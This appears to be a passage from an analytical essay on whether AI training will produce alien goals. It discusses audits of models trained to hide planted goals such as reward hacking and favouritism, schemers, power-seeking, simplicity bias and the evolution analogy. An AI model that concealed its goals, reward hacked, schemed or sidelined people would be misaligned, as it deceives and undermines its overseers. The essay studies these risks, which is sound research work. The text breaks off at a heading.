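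Armstrong and Mindermann think people understand one another because we share assumptions about what people want and what mistakes they make, which we could not have learned from observation alone. For example, we know roughly what an aunt might want from a game with her nephew. It is much less clear which assumptions to make about an AI.

All of these explanations fit Ana's current behaviour, but they predict different behaviour if her planning improves. If the Ana who wants the opposite learned to pick the highest score, she would start leaving her umbrella at home in the rain. The choice of explanation therefore matters even to someone who thinks goals are only patterns of behaviour. Developers improve an AI's planning whenever they build a more capable version, so two accounts of its goals that predict the same behaviour today may predict different behaviour in its successor.

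This problem is the same for every goal. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem puts no restriction on *R*, so the behaviour of a saint and the behaviour of a machine that wants staples are equally open to rival explanations. In their notation, the probability of the behaviour given the goal is

P(π | *R*) = Σ over *p* of P(π | *R*, *p*) P(*p*),

and it has no value until somebody says which planners are likely. The failure to read a goal from behaviour without such assumptions is therefore no evidence at all that the goal is alien. But the theorem covers only behaviour, and developers can also inspect a network's internal activity and the data that trained it.

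### Searching for planted goals

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 Anthropic experiment that tested whether investigators could find a goal planted in a model. The researchers gave the model the objective of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in a scoring system, and then trained it to conceal that objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what it was hiding, and three of them found it.

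The same people can't play such a game twice, so Sheshadri and colleagues built a version in which an AI agent does the investigating. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They used two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess, which made 56 models. Their investigator, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The researchers counted a run as a success if any guess was right.

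The investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best additional tool, a second model that wrote varied document openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58 per cent. Results also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target. Averaged over all the tools, the success rate was 51.3 per cent on the easiest kind of target and 22.2 per cent on the hardest.

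Many of the behaviours that investigators missed were familiar ones. One set of models gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally, which is how some employees behave around the boss. The basic investigator rarely noticed this. It was then given a tool that made the model being tested write the user's next message, and the model kept inventing users who said they worked at Anthropic. This led the investigator to check how the model treated such people, and it caught the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. The investigator spotted flattery easily because the models flattered people in ordinary conversation.

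Investigators often fail to find human-like goals, and we can roughly estimate how much such a failure should raise the probability that a goal is alien. Suppose an audit always misses an alien goal and misses a human-like one 64.5 per cent of the time, the rate at which the basic investigator missed the planted behaviours. If the two kinds of goal were equally likely before the audit, a failure would raise the probability of an alien goal to at most 61 per cent. With the best tool, which missed 42 per cent, the maximum would be 70 per cent. Both figures are probably too high for real systems, since goals planted by narrow training may, as Sheshadri and colleagues think, be easier to find than goals that emerge in more diffuse ways.

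They also found that thinking of the right hypothesis is harder than testing it. One set of models became much more peppy as a conversation went on. The investigator read summaries that described this directly but mistook it for flattery. An alien goal would presumably be even harder to think of, which is a better reason than concealment to expect audits to fail more often for alien goals. The investigators could also find misalignment that wasn't there, because models often admitted to misalignment they didn't have when researchers adjusted their internal activity to make them more honest.

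### A range in place of a number

Since failed checks barely change the odds, a forecast depends on the probability you start with. The even odds above were only a convenience, and some philosophers think no single starting number is correct when evidence is this thin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a coin that has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses with a coin nobody has ever tossed. Someone who must choose one number will probably give heads a probability of one half for both coins, despite knowing a great deal about the first and nothing about the second. An imprecise credence, which is a set of probabilities often summarised as a range, can represent this difference by assigning one half to the first coin and the whole range from 0 to 1 to the second.

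The philosopher James Joyce, who defends this approach, suggests thinking of the set as a committee whose members each have a definite opinion. On the question of alien goals, one member might find Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about curiosity convincing and say 90 per cent. Another might trust the persona account and say 5 per cent. The committee's range is then 5 to 90 per cent, and each member revises their opinion separately by Bayes' rule. After the failed check, with its likelihood ratio of 1.04, the range is 5.2 to 90.4 per cent. An observation five times as likely if the AI's goals are alien as if they aren't would move it to between 21 and 98 per cent.

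A person can also use a range of probabilities to express the kind of ignorance that Norton says a single probability cannot. For example, they can give "some letter" and "the letter K" the same range of 0 to 1.

But evidence cannot narrow a range of 0 to 1. For every probability strictly between 0 and 1, some committee member held it before seeing the evidence and some member will hold it afterwards, so the range stays the same. Philosophers call this belief inertia. Peter Walley, a statistician who developed much of the theory, was untroubled by it because he thought complete ignorance was a trivial state of little practical use. The problem is serious for the question of AI goals, because no discovery about AI could change the view of someone who holds that the probability of alien goals could be anything at all. If she instead starts with a range of 1 to 99 per cent, three independent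 observations, each five times as likely if the goals are alien as if they are not, will raise the bottom of her range to 56 per cent. But she then needs a reason for excluding the extremes, and she must find it in what people know about training.

### What a bet reveals

A standard objection to probability ranges is that accepting or refusing any bet implies a specific probability. In the LessWrong debate over Bertrand's paradox, the commenter who thought friendly goals were rare asked the author to imagine a separate world whose superintelligence could not affect us. Someone offers you a billion dollars if it doesn't kill everyone there, and you pay one cent if it does. The commenter argued that refusing would be absurd and that accepting implies a probability.

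Accepting the bet, however, reveals very little about how likely someone thinks survival is. The bet is worth taking if the probability of survival is above about one in a hundred billion, so anyone with a range of 5 to 90 per cent, or of 1 to 99, would take it. The author replied that he did have some implied probabilities, but was unwilling to bet near even odds and more willing further away from them, as someone with a range would be.

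*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) gives a rule that produces this pattern by valuing a bet at its lowest expected value across the range. Suppose one ticket pays $100 if a system's goal turns out to be alien, and another pays $100 if it does not. If your range for an alien goal is 5 to 90 per cent, you would value the first ticket at $5 and the second at $10. A person with a single probability would value the two at $100 together. The LessWrong post's author pointed to infra-Bayesianism, a related approach. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) uses it for learning agents that plan by lowest expected value. Each model these agents consider includes a fixed amount as well as a set of probabilities.

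People's choices do not always reveal a single probability either. In an experiment devised by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but also on "not red" than on "not blue". The first choice implies that they think red is more likely than blue, and the second implies the reverse. Some later experiments suggest that fewer people choose this way than psychologists once thought.

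Adam Elga's *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010) raises a stronger objection, using two bets offered one after the other. Applied to AI, bet A loses you $10 if the goal is alien and wins you $15 otherwise, and bet B wins you $15 if the goal is alien and loses you $10 otherwise. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. A person with a single probability will always want at least one of them, because A is attractive below 60 per cent and B is attractive above 40. But with a range of 5 to 90 per cent and the lowest-value rule, A is worth −$7.50 and B is worth −$8.75, so you would refuse both and miss a certain $5.

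Elga considers fixing this by betting as if your probability were the midpoint of your range, here 47.5 per cent. He rejects the idea because it makes the range pointless. If your evidence is too weak to determine an exact probability, it is very strange for it to determine the value of a ticket to the cent.

Other philosophers have found rules that forbid refusing both bets even if you use ranges, as Elga has acknowledged in a correction. Katie Steele and Seamus Bradley point out that those rules give odd advice in other cases, and they think it is acceptable for a rule to permit refusing both bets. In my example you would also know that both bets were coming, so you could treat them as a package worth $5. Elga's case shows that people with ranges can lose out by judging each choice separately, but it gives no reason to think that the evidence about an AI's goals supports one particular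 number.

### From some misalignment to catastrophe

People who make no forecast about alien goals may still expect disaster because they think an AI's goals are bound to be wrong somehow. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the step from wrong goals to disaster needs much more support than it has received. One argument he criticizes is that power helps with almost any goal, so AIs with almost any goal will seek it. He answers that money would help with many of his own goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To predict catastrophe, one has to show that AIs will care so little about human disempowerment that they will accept it to gain power.

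Thorstad accepts that faulty rewards and unfamiliar situations will produce some misaligned goals, meaning goals that are undesirable from a human point of view. One agent, rewarded for keeping down the number of visibly dry tomato plants, put a bucket over its head so that it saw none. Another had learned to open chests with keys, but where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests.

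Thorstad also accepts that some misalignment will escape detection. But a system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would count as misaligned, and nobody would fear it. To predict disaster, one must assume that AIs will give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or will value something else so much that it outweighs any such loss. Thorstad says that no known example of a badly generalised goal comes close to this, and that many of the examples involve very simple systems.

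This is a good objection to anyone who argues from "some misalignment" to "catastrophic misalignment". Thorstad's suggestion that capable language models are unlikely to go badly wrong is less well supported. He told GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave the right moral reasons. But a model that only pretended to be good would have given the same answer, so the refusal is weak evidence of what the model would do with real power.

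Thorstad also expects bad generalisation to become rarer as systems grow more capable and train on a wider range of situations, "much as it does in humans". This forecast assumes that AIs generalise similarly to us. Someone who suspends judgement about whether AIs' goals will be alien should suspend judgement about this forecast too.

### Whether the forecast can be tested

Another complaint is that the alien-goals forecast makes no predictions anyone can check. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) raise it against Yudkowsky and Soares in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They ask for a theory with some evidence behind it, not for evidence of an existing hostile superintelligence, and they call a theory of AI training that predicts nothing about today's systems "functionally unfalsifiable".

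Barnett and his two colleagues co-founded Mechanize, an AI company, and first published the essay on its website. They begin by acknowledging that critics think their work will destroy the world. The company's business would suffer if many people came to believe Yudkowsky and Soares, so Barnett and his colleagues have a commercial interest in the matter, though their arguments could still be sound.

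Yudkowsky and Soares hold that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its goals, because its developers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that you could doubt anyone's motives in this way. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office may be generous or may be planning to poison everybody, and most of the possible goals that involve sharing cookies may not be generous. We would still think the poisoning theory implausible without specific evidence for it.

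The cookie example works because we know a great deal about colleagues, and hardly any of them are poisoners. It is a good objection to counting possible goals, as Yudkowsky and Soares do when they argue that most goals behind friendly role-playing would lead to bad outcomes. But it cannot show that an AI's goals are human-like, because we lack the same experience with advanced AIs. If today's chatbots are equally likely to behave in a friendly way whether their goals are alien or human-like, that behaviour supports neither view.

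Barnett and colleagues weaken their charge that the theory of alien drives cannot be tested by also arguing that the evidence goes against it. Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of misbehaviour by existing models that they say the theory would predict, and Barnett and colleagues answer that all six look human. If those incidents count against the theory, it can be tested. A narrower charge still stands, which is that Yudkowsky and Soares do not say in advance which observations would count against the theory, so they can explain each new result after the fact.

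Defenders of pessimism have also argued that both sides' views are equally untestable. One imagined people watching a fire that threatens a dog. If they agree that the fire will grow and disagree only about whether it will kill the dog, nothing that happens before the end can support one view over the other. This is fair where both sides expect the same things until the end. But the persona account makes predictions about existing models, including which bad traits will appear together, and some of these have come true.

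Readers of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that logical arguments count as evidence too, since some dangers will appear only in very capable systems. An engineer can reasonably predict that a dam will burst at a water level it has never reached. We believe her because engineers have tested her theory on many other structures, and Barnett and colleagues are asking for similar tests of the theory behind the forecast of alien goals. Without them, that forecast could still be true, but we should be less confident in it. The lack of tests doesn't support a forecast of human-like goals either.

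### Caution without a forecast

People who make no forecast about an AI's goals may still want developers to be careful. A regulator who refuses to approve an untested drug isn't predicting that it is poisonous. The same reasoning could apply to AI, but not knowing an AI's goals isn't enough on its own to justify caution.

Suppose that releasing a system now would bring 1 unit of benefit, that a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm, and that waiting would do neither good nor harm. If the probability of catastrophe is *q*, the expected value of release is about 1 − 1,000*q*, which is positive only if *q* is below 0.1 per cent. Suppose also that the committee, which puts the probability of alien goals between 5 and 90 per cent, agrees that alien goals would have a one in ten chance of leading to catastrophe. Then *q* lies between 0.5 and 9 per cent, so every member favours waiting. *Blurring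 Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014) reports Joyce's rule that you must prefer one act to another if every member assigns it a higher expected value. Under this rule, the committee must prefer waiting, although its members disagree widely about the AI's goals.

They agree only because of the numbers about harm. Alien goals can be harmless, so someone has to argue that a substantial share of them would be dangerous. The one-in-ten figure used here is invented. The argument also works without alien goals, since ordinary ambition in an AI could justify the same caution.

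Suppose the committee also includes a member who thinks the probability of catastrophe is only 0.01 per cent. She favours releasing the system, which she values at 0.9 units, so Joyce's rule no longer settles the choice. The lowest-value rule still favours waiting, because the most pessimistic member values release at −89 units. But under that rule the most pessimistic member decides everything, and someone more pessimistic can always be found. A person who followed it and took the poisoning theory seriously would never eat a colleague's cookies. So a defender of caution has to explain why the committee should include a pessimistic view of AI but not the poisoning theory. The reason could be a plausible account of how training might produce a dangerous goal, which is easier to give than an argument that it probably will.

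Waiting may also have risks. Suppose there is a 0.5 per cent chance that a less careful developer will cause an equally bad catastrophe in the meantime. Waiting is then worth −5 units. The most optimistic of the original members, who puts *q* at 0.5 per cent, values release at −4 units and now prefers it, so the original committee splits too. Anyone arguing for caution has to compare the risks of release with the risks of waiting, and people who are uncertain about an AI's goals are likely to be uncertain about its rivals too.

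Finally, anyone who asks developers to wait should be able to say what evidence would change her mind. A drug regulator can name the trial results that would lead to approval. For AI, the evidence might include audits that reliably find planted goals, including strange ones, and then find nothing alarming in the system itself. But if someone's probability that an AI's goals are alien ranges from 0 to 1, belief inertia would leave that range unchanged after every successful audit.

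## What training itself makes likely

To escape belief inertia, someone who thinks the probability of alien goals could be anything from 0 to 1 must start with a reason to think some goals are more likely than others. The training process is the obvious place to look for one. Belrose and Pope, Hubinger, and Carlsmith all doubt that we should treat all possible goals as equally likely, but they disagree about what to assume instead. One option is to weight goals by how strongly the training method's inductive biases favor them. Researchers have measured one such bias, a preference for simple functions, in networks small enough to study in detail.

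### Why some functions take up more room than others

A network's function is the output it gives for each possible input. Many settings of the weights can produce the same function, and some functions are produced by far more settings than others.

A network with only two adjustable numbers, *w* and *b*, is enough to show this. It takes an input *x*, which is either 0 or 1, and answers yes if *wx* + *b* is above zero. It can compute four functions: yes to both inputs, no to both, yes only to 0, and yes only to 1. Suppose you pick *w* and *b* at random between −1 and 1. The answer to 0 is yes when *b* is positive, which is half the time. In a quarter of those cases, *w* is negative enough to make the answer to 1 no. So "yes to both" takes up 3/8 of the settings and "yes only to 0" takes up 1/8. By symmetry, "no to both" takes up 3/8 and "yes only to 1" takes up 1/8. The two simplest functions,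 which give the same answer to both inputs, therefore take up three quarters of the settings.

Now suppose the network gets one training example, in which the answer to 0 is yes. Two functions fit it equally well. If you chose at random among the settings that fit, you would get "yes to both" three times out of four.

Gradient descent also favours "yes to both", but less strongly than random choice does. Half of the random starting points already have a positive *b*, so they need no training, and three quarters of those give "yes to both". In the other half, training raises *b* until it is just above zero. It doesn't change *w*, because *w* has no effect when the input is 0. The answer to 1 then depends on whether *w* is positive, which is an even chance. Overall, gradient descent arrives at "yes to both" five times out of eight.

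For a network of any size, the probability of getting a function *f* from random weights is

P(*f*) = ∫ 1[*M*(*θ*) = *f*] P(*θ*) d*θ*.

Here *θ* is a setting of the weights, *M*(*θ*) is the function those weights compute, and the square bracket equals 1 if that function is *f* and 0 otherwise. P(*f*) is therefore the share of weight space that computes *f*. This is the measure the counting argument lacked, provided that training roughly follows it.

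### Measuring the preference for simplicity

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, estimated these shares for a network that takes seven yes-or-no inputs and gives one yes-or-no answer. There are 128 possible inputs, so a function is a list of 128 answers, and there are about 3.4 × 10^38 such lists. They set the weights at random up to ten billion times and counted how often each function came up.

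If all the functions had been equally likely, they would almost certainly never have seen the same one twice. Instead, the *r*-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(89*r*). On this pattern, the most common function comes up about once in 89 tries, and the rarest is about 39 orders of magnitude less likely. They measured how simple a function was by how far a compression method could shorten its list of answers. A list of 128 noes shrinks to almost nothing, while a list made by tossing a coin hardly shrinks at all. All the functions that came up often were simple.

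This agrees with a general result from the mathematics of information, which says that

P(*f*) ≤ 2^(−*aK*(*f*) + *b*),

where *K*(*f*) is the complexity of the function, and *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the network. The formula sets only an upper limit. A complex function has to be rare, but a simple function can be rare too, so showing that a goal is simple does not show that training favours it.

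These results concern random weights. To apply them to training, Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed that gradient descent picks more or less evenly among the weight settings that fit the training data. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested that assumption in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the usual version, which adjusts the weights after every few examples.) In their main test, they trained a network to tell whether handwritten digits were odd or even, using 10,000 images, until it got every one right. They then recorded its answers to 100 new images. There are about 1.3 × 10^30 possible patterns of answers to those 100 images, all consistent with perfect answers in training.

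They repeated the training a million times from different random starting weights. They also estimated how often each pattern would come up if they drew weights at random and kept only those that got all the training images right. In both cases, the same few tens of patterns made up 90 per cent of the results. A pattern's two probabilities usually differed by less than a factor of ten, although the average pattern would come up only about once in 10^30 tries. The researchers found similar agreement for photographs of clothes, film reviews and radar signals, and for several variants of gradient descent.

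The match between trained and random networks was close but not exact. On average, the trained networks got 1.88 per cent of the new images wrong, against 1.61 per cent for the random ones, and choices such as the number of examples per step shifted the probabilities a little. The estimate for random weights also relied on an approximation that treats the network as infinitely wide.

Even so, simplicity may not have been what made these networks succeed. Earlier studies had not tested this by weakening the networks' preference for simplicity, which is usually hard to change. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Mingard, Rees and colleagues did so using other researchers' recent finding that the preference weakens in some networks when the starting weights come from a wider range. They again used seven yes-or-no inputs, and compared versions of a ten-layer network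 with narrower and wider ranges of starting weights. They trained each version on 64 of the 128 possible input combinations and tested it on the other 64.

About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the 64 training answers, and a learner that picked one of these evenly at random did no better than chance on the remaining answers. The network with the strong preference for simple functions did well when the correct function was simple. The network with the weaker preference did much worse, even though its simplest functions still had about 10^25 times the average probability. Both did badly when the correct function was very complex.

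Such a large advantage can be too small because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. To keep complex functions from dominating, the weight of each function has to halve with each extra bit. About 2^*K* functions of complexity *K* would then each have a weight of about 2^(−*K*), so their total weight would be about the same at every *K*. If the weight fell only as 2^(−0.9*K*), the functions of complexity 110 would together have about a thousand times the weight of those of complexity 10. In the network that learned well, the growth in the number of functions and the fall in their weight almost cancelled.

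The strong preference for simple functions could also lead the network to a wrong answer. When Mingard and colleagues trained it from 1,000 starting points, the function it learned most often was typically simpler than the correct one.

### From toy networks to language models

A network with seven inputs is very different from a chatbot. In the *Peer Review File* that the journal released for the 2025 study, one referee says that nobody uses such a network in practice and suggests that an honest title would ask only whether ten-layer networks with seven yes-or-no inputs are biased toward simple functions. The researchers answered that physicists learn about magnets from the drastically simplified Ising model, and that their results changed little when they treated the network as infinitely wide. They also found that drawing the starting weights from a wider range made larger networks worse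 at classifying digits and photographs of objects. The referee did not change their mind, but two others recommended publication, one only after the researchers explained what their work added to existing theory.

The researchers have a good answer on size, but training a language model differs from these experiments in other ways. They started from random weights and trained each network until it made no mistakes on its examples, whereas a language model never predicts every next word correctly. Post-training starts from a model that has already learned a great deal, not from random weights, so what matters is how much of the weight space near that model produces each goal. Turner's complaint that nobody can estimate such volumes for goals applies here too. Mingard and colleagues themselves think much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the training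 algorithm adds to the one already present in random weights.

So the experiments are strong evidence against treating all functions as equally likely, and good evidence that networks commonly have some bias toward simplicity. They are much weaker evidence about which goal a language model will acquire, partly because it is unclear which goals are simple.

### Simple in which language?

The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how simple a function it learns. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018) reports that the network that did best on new data had about 10,000 times as many weights as the smallest one that could fit the training data. Training favors simplicity in the function a network computes, and a huge network can compute a simple function.

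The complexity of a function is the length of its shortest description, which depends on the language used to describe it. Valle Pérez and colleagues stress that the compression method they used to measure complexity is not fundamental. They also tried several other measures, including the size of the smallest logical expression that gives the same answers as the function. The measures broadly agreed but differed in which regularities they captured, and the researchers leave open which one best captures the regularities of the real world.

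Whether making hydrogen is a simpler goal than keeping people healthy depends on the language used to describe them. In the language of physics, a hydrogen atom is a proton and an electron, while a definition of health would be very long, but in the language of a hospital, "health" is as short as "hydrogen". Mathematicians have proved that switching from one general-purpose programming language to another changes the length of the shortest description of anything by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that translates between them. But that amount can be much greater than the difference in length between the descriptions of two goals, so the proof doesn't settle which goal is simpler.

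Even if human values are complicated, training that favors simple goals need not miss them if the system can use concepts it has already learned from human writing, such as health. People sometimes argue that such training will miss them, and this is right if the system has to define its goals in terms of physics.

### Twenty bits

Suppose a model has learned about a million concepts, or 2^20. Specifying which one a goal is built on then takes only 20 bits, the answers to 20 yes-or-no questions. Carlsmith makes a similar calculation with 2^50 concepts.

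A goal could instead involve something for which the model has no concept, such as one particular jumble of coloured tiles that takes 1,000 bits to describe. AI safety researchers call meaningless goals like this squiggles. If each extra bit halves a goal's weight, the goal with the 20-bit address has 2^980 times the squiggle's weight, a factor with 296 digits. So the model can specify human concepts in few bits, and a preference for simplicity does not push it towards any particular squiggle.

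But the same 20 bits could also point to any wrong concept. If the intended goal is honesty and all the addresses are equally long, a preference for simplicity gives it about one chance in a million. The addresses might differ in length, though, because an efficient code gives the shortest ones to the concepts used most often. A concept that came up in one thought in a thousand would need only about 10 bits. Honesty may well have a short address for this reason, but approval and success may too.

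Training examples must narrow down the remaining candidate goals. Carlsmith calculates that if each round of training halves the candidates, 20 rounds could reduce a million to about one. In practice, though, some wrong goals earn the same rewards as the right one. If raters approve of helpful answers and no others, a model that wants to help and one that wants approval will earn the same rewards, however many rounds there are. Most goals that survive this way are close to the intended one, like the round gold objects in Carlsmith's example, and people would readily understand them. But a schemer could survive with any concept as its real goal, even hydrogen, so the forecast still depends on how likely training is to produce schemers.

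The argument against squiggles also has a gap. Each squiggle has a negligible weight, but up to 2^1000 of them have descriptions 1,000 bits long, so their combined weight can reach 2^1000 × 2^(−1000) = 1. The weights of the million concepts also add up to 2^20 × 2^(−20) = 1. Mingard and colleagues found the same cancellation in the seven-input network. Simplicity alone therefore does not make squiggles unlikely as a group. Byrnes's imaginary design, which leaves its goal blank and pursues whatever fills the blank, relies on this fact.

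Squiggles would be that likely only if the network could read any thousand bits in its weights as the description of a goal. Pretraining produces concepts because they help predict text, and it is hard to see how it would also produce a mechanism for reading arbitrary bits as a goal. Without one, nearly all the probability stays with goals that people can understand. Comparing the lengths of descriptions can't establish this, because it depends on how networks are built.

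### Whether the simplest goal is the wrong one

Pessimists can expect misaligned goals even if they don't expect squiggles. In a 2022 list of reasons why advanced AI would be lethal, Yudkowsky argued that human raters make regular, predictable mistakes. The best explanation of their ratings will predict the mistakes too, so a system that learned exactly what earns high ratings would not have learned what people want. On this view, the simplest goal that fits the training data is misaligned, and a preference for simplicity makes the problem worse.

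Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, argue that training could go wrong even with perfect data. They imagine a constitution and thousands of pages of specifications that together define exactly one way of behaving well. Following all of it would require learning many exceptions and fine moral distinctions, but a shortcut that complies in most cases could be much simpler.

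To work out when the shortcut would win, they use singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed over more than twenty years. In this theory a solution counts as simple, roughly, if the weights around it can vary a lot without spoiling its answers. Let *s* be the shortcut's advantage in simplicity, *g* its extra error per training example, and *n* the number of examples. Leaving out smaller terms,

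log [P(shortcut) / P(intended)] ≈ *s* log *n* − *g n*.

Suppose *s* is 50 and *g* is 0.01. After 10,000 examples the right-hand side is about 460 − 100 = 360, so the shortcut is far more probable. After 100,000 examples it is about 576 − 1,000 = −424, so the intended solution is far more probable. The switch happens at about 54,500 examples. So developers get what they asked for if they train on enough data, but otherwise they may get a simplified version of it.

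The formula also implies that more data will not help if the shortcut makes no extra errors on the training data. In that case *g* is zero, and each further example of the same kind makes the shortcut more probable. This happens with a model whose goal is approval if approval and help always go together in training. To correct it, developers need examples in which helping and getting approval require different responses.

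Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues offer this as a proof of concept. Most results in singular learning theory apply to Bayesian inference, in which the learner assigns a probability to every possible setting of the network's weights, and gradient descent does not always find the most probable settings. However, the researchers cite an experiment with small transformers, the type of network behind language models, in which training moved towards a simpler solution first and a more complex one later, as the theory would suggest. The simpler solution worked on new problems and the more complex one relied on memorising, so simplicity can favour the solution developers want.

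People would also recognise the paper's examples of dangerous patterns. An AI might learn from its data that human decisions are comparatively poor, and then sideline people without ever openly contradicting them, as many managers have done to their colleagues. If the paper is right, there is reason to expect wrong goals, but hardly any reason to expect alien ones.

Belrose and Pope's addition example supports a more hopeful expectation, because the correct rule was among the solutions that training favoured. Likewise, if a model behaves honestly across a very wide range of examples, plain honesty may be the simplest rule that fits them, since a rule that permits lying on certain occasions must also specify those occasions. They also argue that a separate slot for goals would be inefficient, which counts against a hidden goal.

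But the training sums all had correct answers. Suppose a teacher marked 20 random sums wrongly. A rule that reproduced all 20 errors would be long, so a learner that prefers simple rules would tend to ignore them if it could. If the teacher instead added one to every total above a thousand, the error would be simple, and the learner would pick it up. Yudkowsky's argument is about systematic errors like this, and human raters surely make some. For example, they may prefer confident answers to accurate ones. The damage depends on how common such errors are and on whether the training data include enough cases that expose them.

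Pessimists cannot simply assume that the simplest goal is a bad one. A critic made this objection in an online debate about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, after one of their supporters had argued that astronomically many different AIs could pass the same training. The critic replied that if networks favour simple functions, most of those AIs are not serious possibilities, and the pessimist has to show that the simplest function is misaligned. The critic still thought it quite probable that AI would kill everyone, and thought the danger was that developers don't know which data would lead to the behaviour they want.

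A supporter of the book replied that a function can be simple without seeming simple to people. Training data contain patterns that people do not notice, and a system that learned them could end up with goals that look bizarre. Research on image classifiers gives some support for this. Altered pictures that fool classifiers often do so through features that people cannot see but that help predict the right label.

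This is a better argument for alien goals than counting, because it describes how ordinary data could produce them. It is strongest for data such as pixels, where people can describe only a few of the patterns a machine can use. Human writing also has statistical quirks that no reader notices, but a quirk that helps a model predict the next word has no obvious connection with what the Assistant character tries to achieve. Anyone who predicts alien goals on this basis would have to explain how training turns a hidden regularity into something a system pursues.

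The critic also disputed the book's suggestion that an AI's preferences might be so chaotic that training it twice would give different results, citing experiments in which researchers connected the final settings of separate training runs by a continuous path of settings that all performed well. In other experiments, one model could use another's internal representations without further training, although the two had learned from different data. The million runs on handwritten digits also support the critic's view, since most of them ended in the same few tens of patterns. But the language of Sullivan and Koller's reasoning models drifted differently in separate runs that started from the same model and data.

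If training systems in the same way produces similar goals each time, developers could study one system's goals to help predict the next one's. This would not show that the goals are human-like, since training could produce the same strange goal every time.

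## Whether natural selection shows what training will do

Experiments on small networks show which functions training favours, but little about what a highly capable mind would want. Natural selection produced the only minds that have built a civilisation, and Yudkowsky and Soares use those minds as their main real-world evidence that an AI's goals will be strange. Selection favoured whatever left more descendants, yet people like ice cream and use contraception. *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson's review of their book, lists these among results that would have been very hard to predict, along with the peacock's liking for giant colourful tails.

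### Why the squirrel hoards nuts

In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, from the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares explain how selection for one thing can produce a desire for another. Many ancestors of today's squirrels died in winter. Ancestors with a slight instinct to hide nuts survived a little more often, and over many generations the instinct became a compulsion. A squirrel hoards because it wants to. It doesn't know that hoarding helps it leave descendants, and it may not even know that hoarding will provide food later.

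A squirrel that wanted only to pass on its genes could in principle store nuts as part of a plan. It would probably do better, since a handful of studies suggest that real squirrels lose more than 70 per cent of the nuts they hide. But the plan requires a brain that understands winter, eating, mating and the links between them, and squirrels had to survive the winter before they could evolve one. Mutation was far more likely to produce an instinct to store nuts. Beavers have a similar instinct to plug holes when they hear running water, and they ignore visible leaks that an experimenter has silenced.

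Hoarding is a proxy, meaning that it was correlated with the selected goal during selection but can later diverge from it. Sweetness is another, because sweet food used to be nutritious and nutrition helped people have children. A few genes could connect the taste of sugar to an existing reward system, whereas building in a concept of health would have taken many more. Once people could make food sweeter than anything in nature, the tastiest diet became an unhealthy one. Yudkowsky and Soares think love and friendship also began as proxies, but value them no less for it.

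Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI developers to natural selection because developers strengthen whatever produces good behaviour without knowing what it is. But the squirrel acquired a proxy because its ancestors lacked the relevant concepts, whereas a language model, as Carlsmith noted, already has them when post-training begins. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect proxies because wanting to help and wanting approval can fit the training data equally well. That is a good reason, but it comes from the training data and doesn't depend on the comparison with natural selection.

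### One process, however many examples

Barnett and colleagues go too far when they complain that the forecast of alien goals relies on an analogy with natural selection instead of evidence. Counting possible goals requires no facts about how minds arise, but natural selection is a real process that has produced minds, and we can learn something about similar processes from its results. The analogy therefore offers some support for the missing premise that human-like goals have little weight. How much support depends on how many independent cases there are and how similar they are to training.

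Ice cream, contraception and the peacock's tail are all examples from natural selection, so they count as a single case. Suppose you think two views are equally likely: that every process that selects minds only by their outward results leaves them with goals other than the one it selected for, or that only half of such processes do. Learning that natural selection did so raises the probability of the first view from 50 to 67 per cent. Counting the examples as three separate processes would wrongly raise it to 89 per cent. Even if you were certain of the first view, you could conclude only that an AI's goals will differ from the intended one, and they could do so without being alien.

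*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, an online essay that accepts some of the pessimists' conclusions, argues that the analogy between natural selection and AI training is out of date. Natural selection might have been a useful guide to AI in 2005, but researchers can now observe how trained systems behave in unfamiliar situations. The essay compares this to estimating war casualties. Most wars kill or wound fewer than a million people, so it is reasonable to expect the same of the next war, but it would be absurd to estimate the casualties of the war in Ukraine that way, because there is direct evidence about that war.

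For the systems that exist today, this is right. But Yudkowsky and Soares are forecasting what will happen when systems become much more capable and can invent options they never had in training. In another dialogue, *The Standard Analogy*, the pessimist Doomimir defends his use of evolution by saying it is our only example of one optimisation process producing a general intelligence inside another. A single example is useful when there are no others, but it becomes less useful as evidence about trained systems accumulates, including evidence about whether their goals change as they become more capable.

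A commenter on the essay said that evolution was only ever one piece of evidence for a more general argument. The argument was that when you adjust a system with a great many parts until it scores well, you cannot learn from the score how the system achieves it, so you cannot say much about how it will behave in new conditions without studying it further. This version is hard to dispute, but it is only a reason for further study, and we cannot use it to predict what that study will find.

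### Hard to foresee, easy to trace

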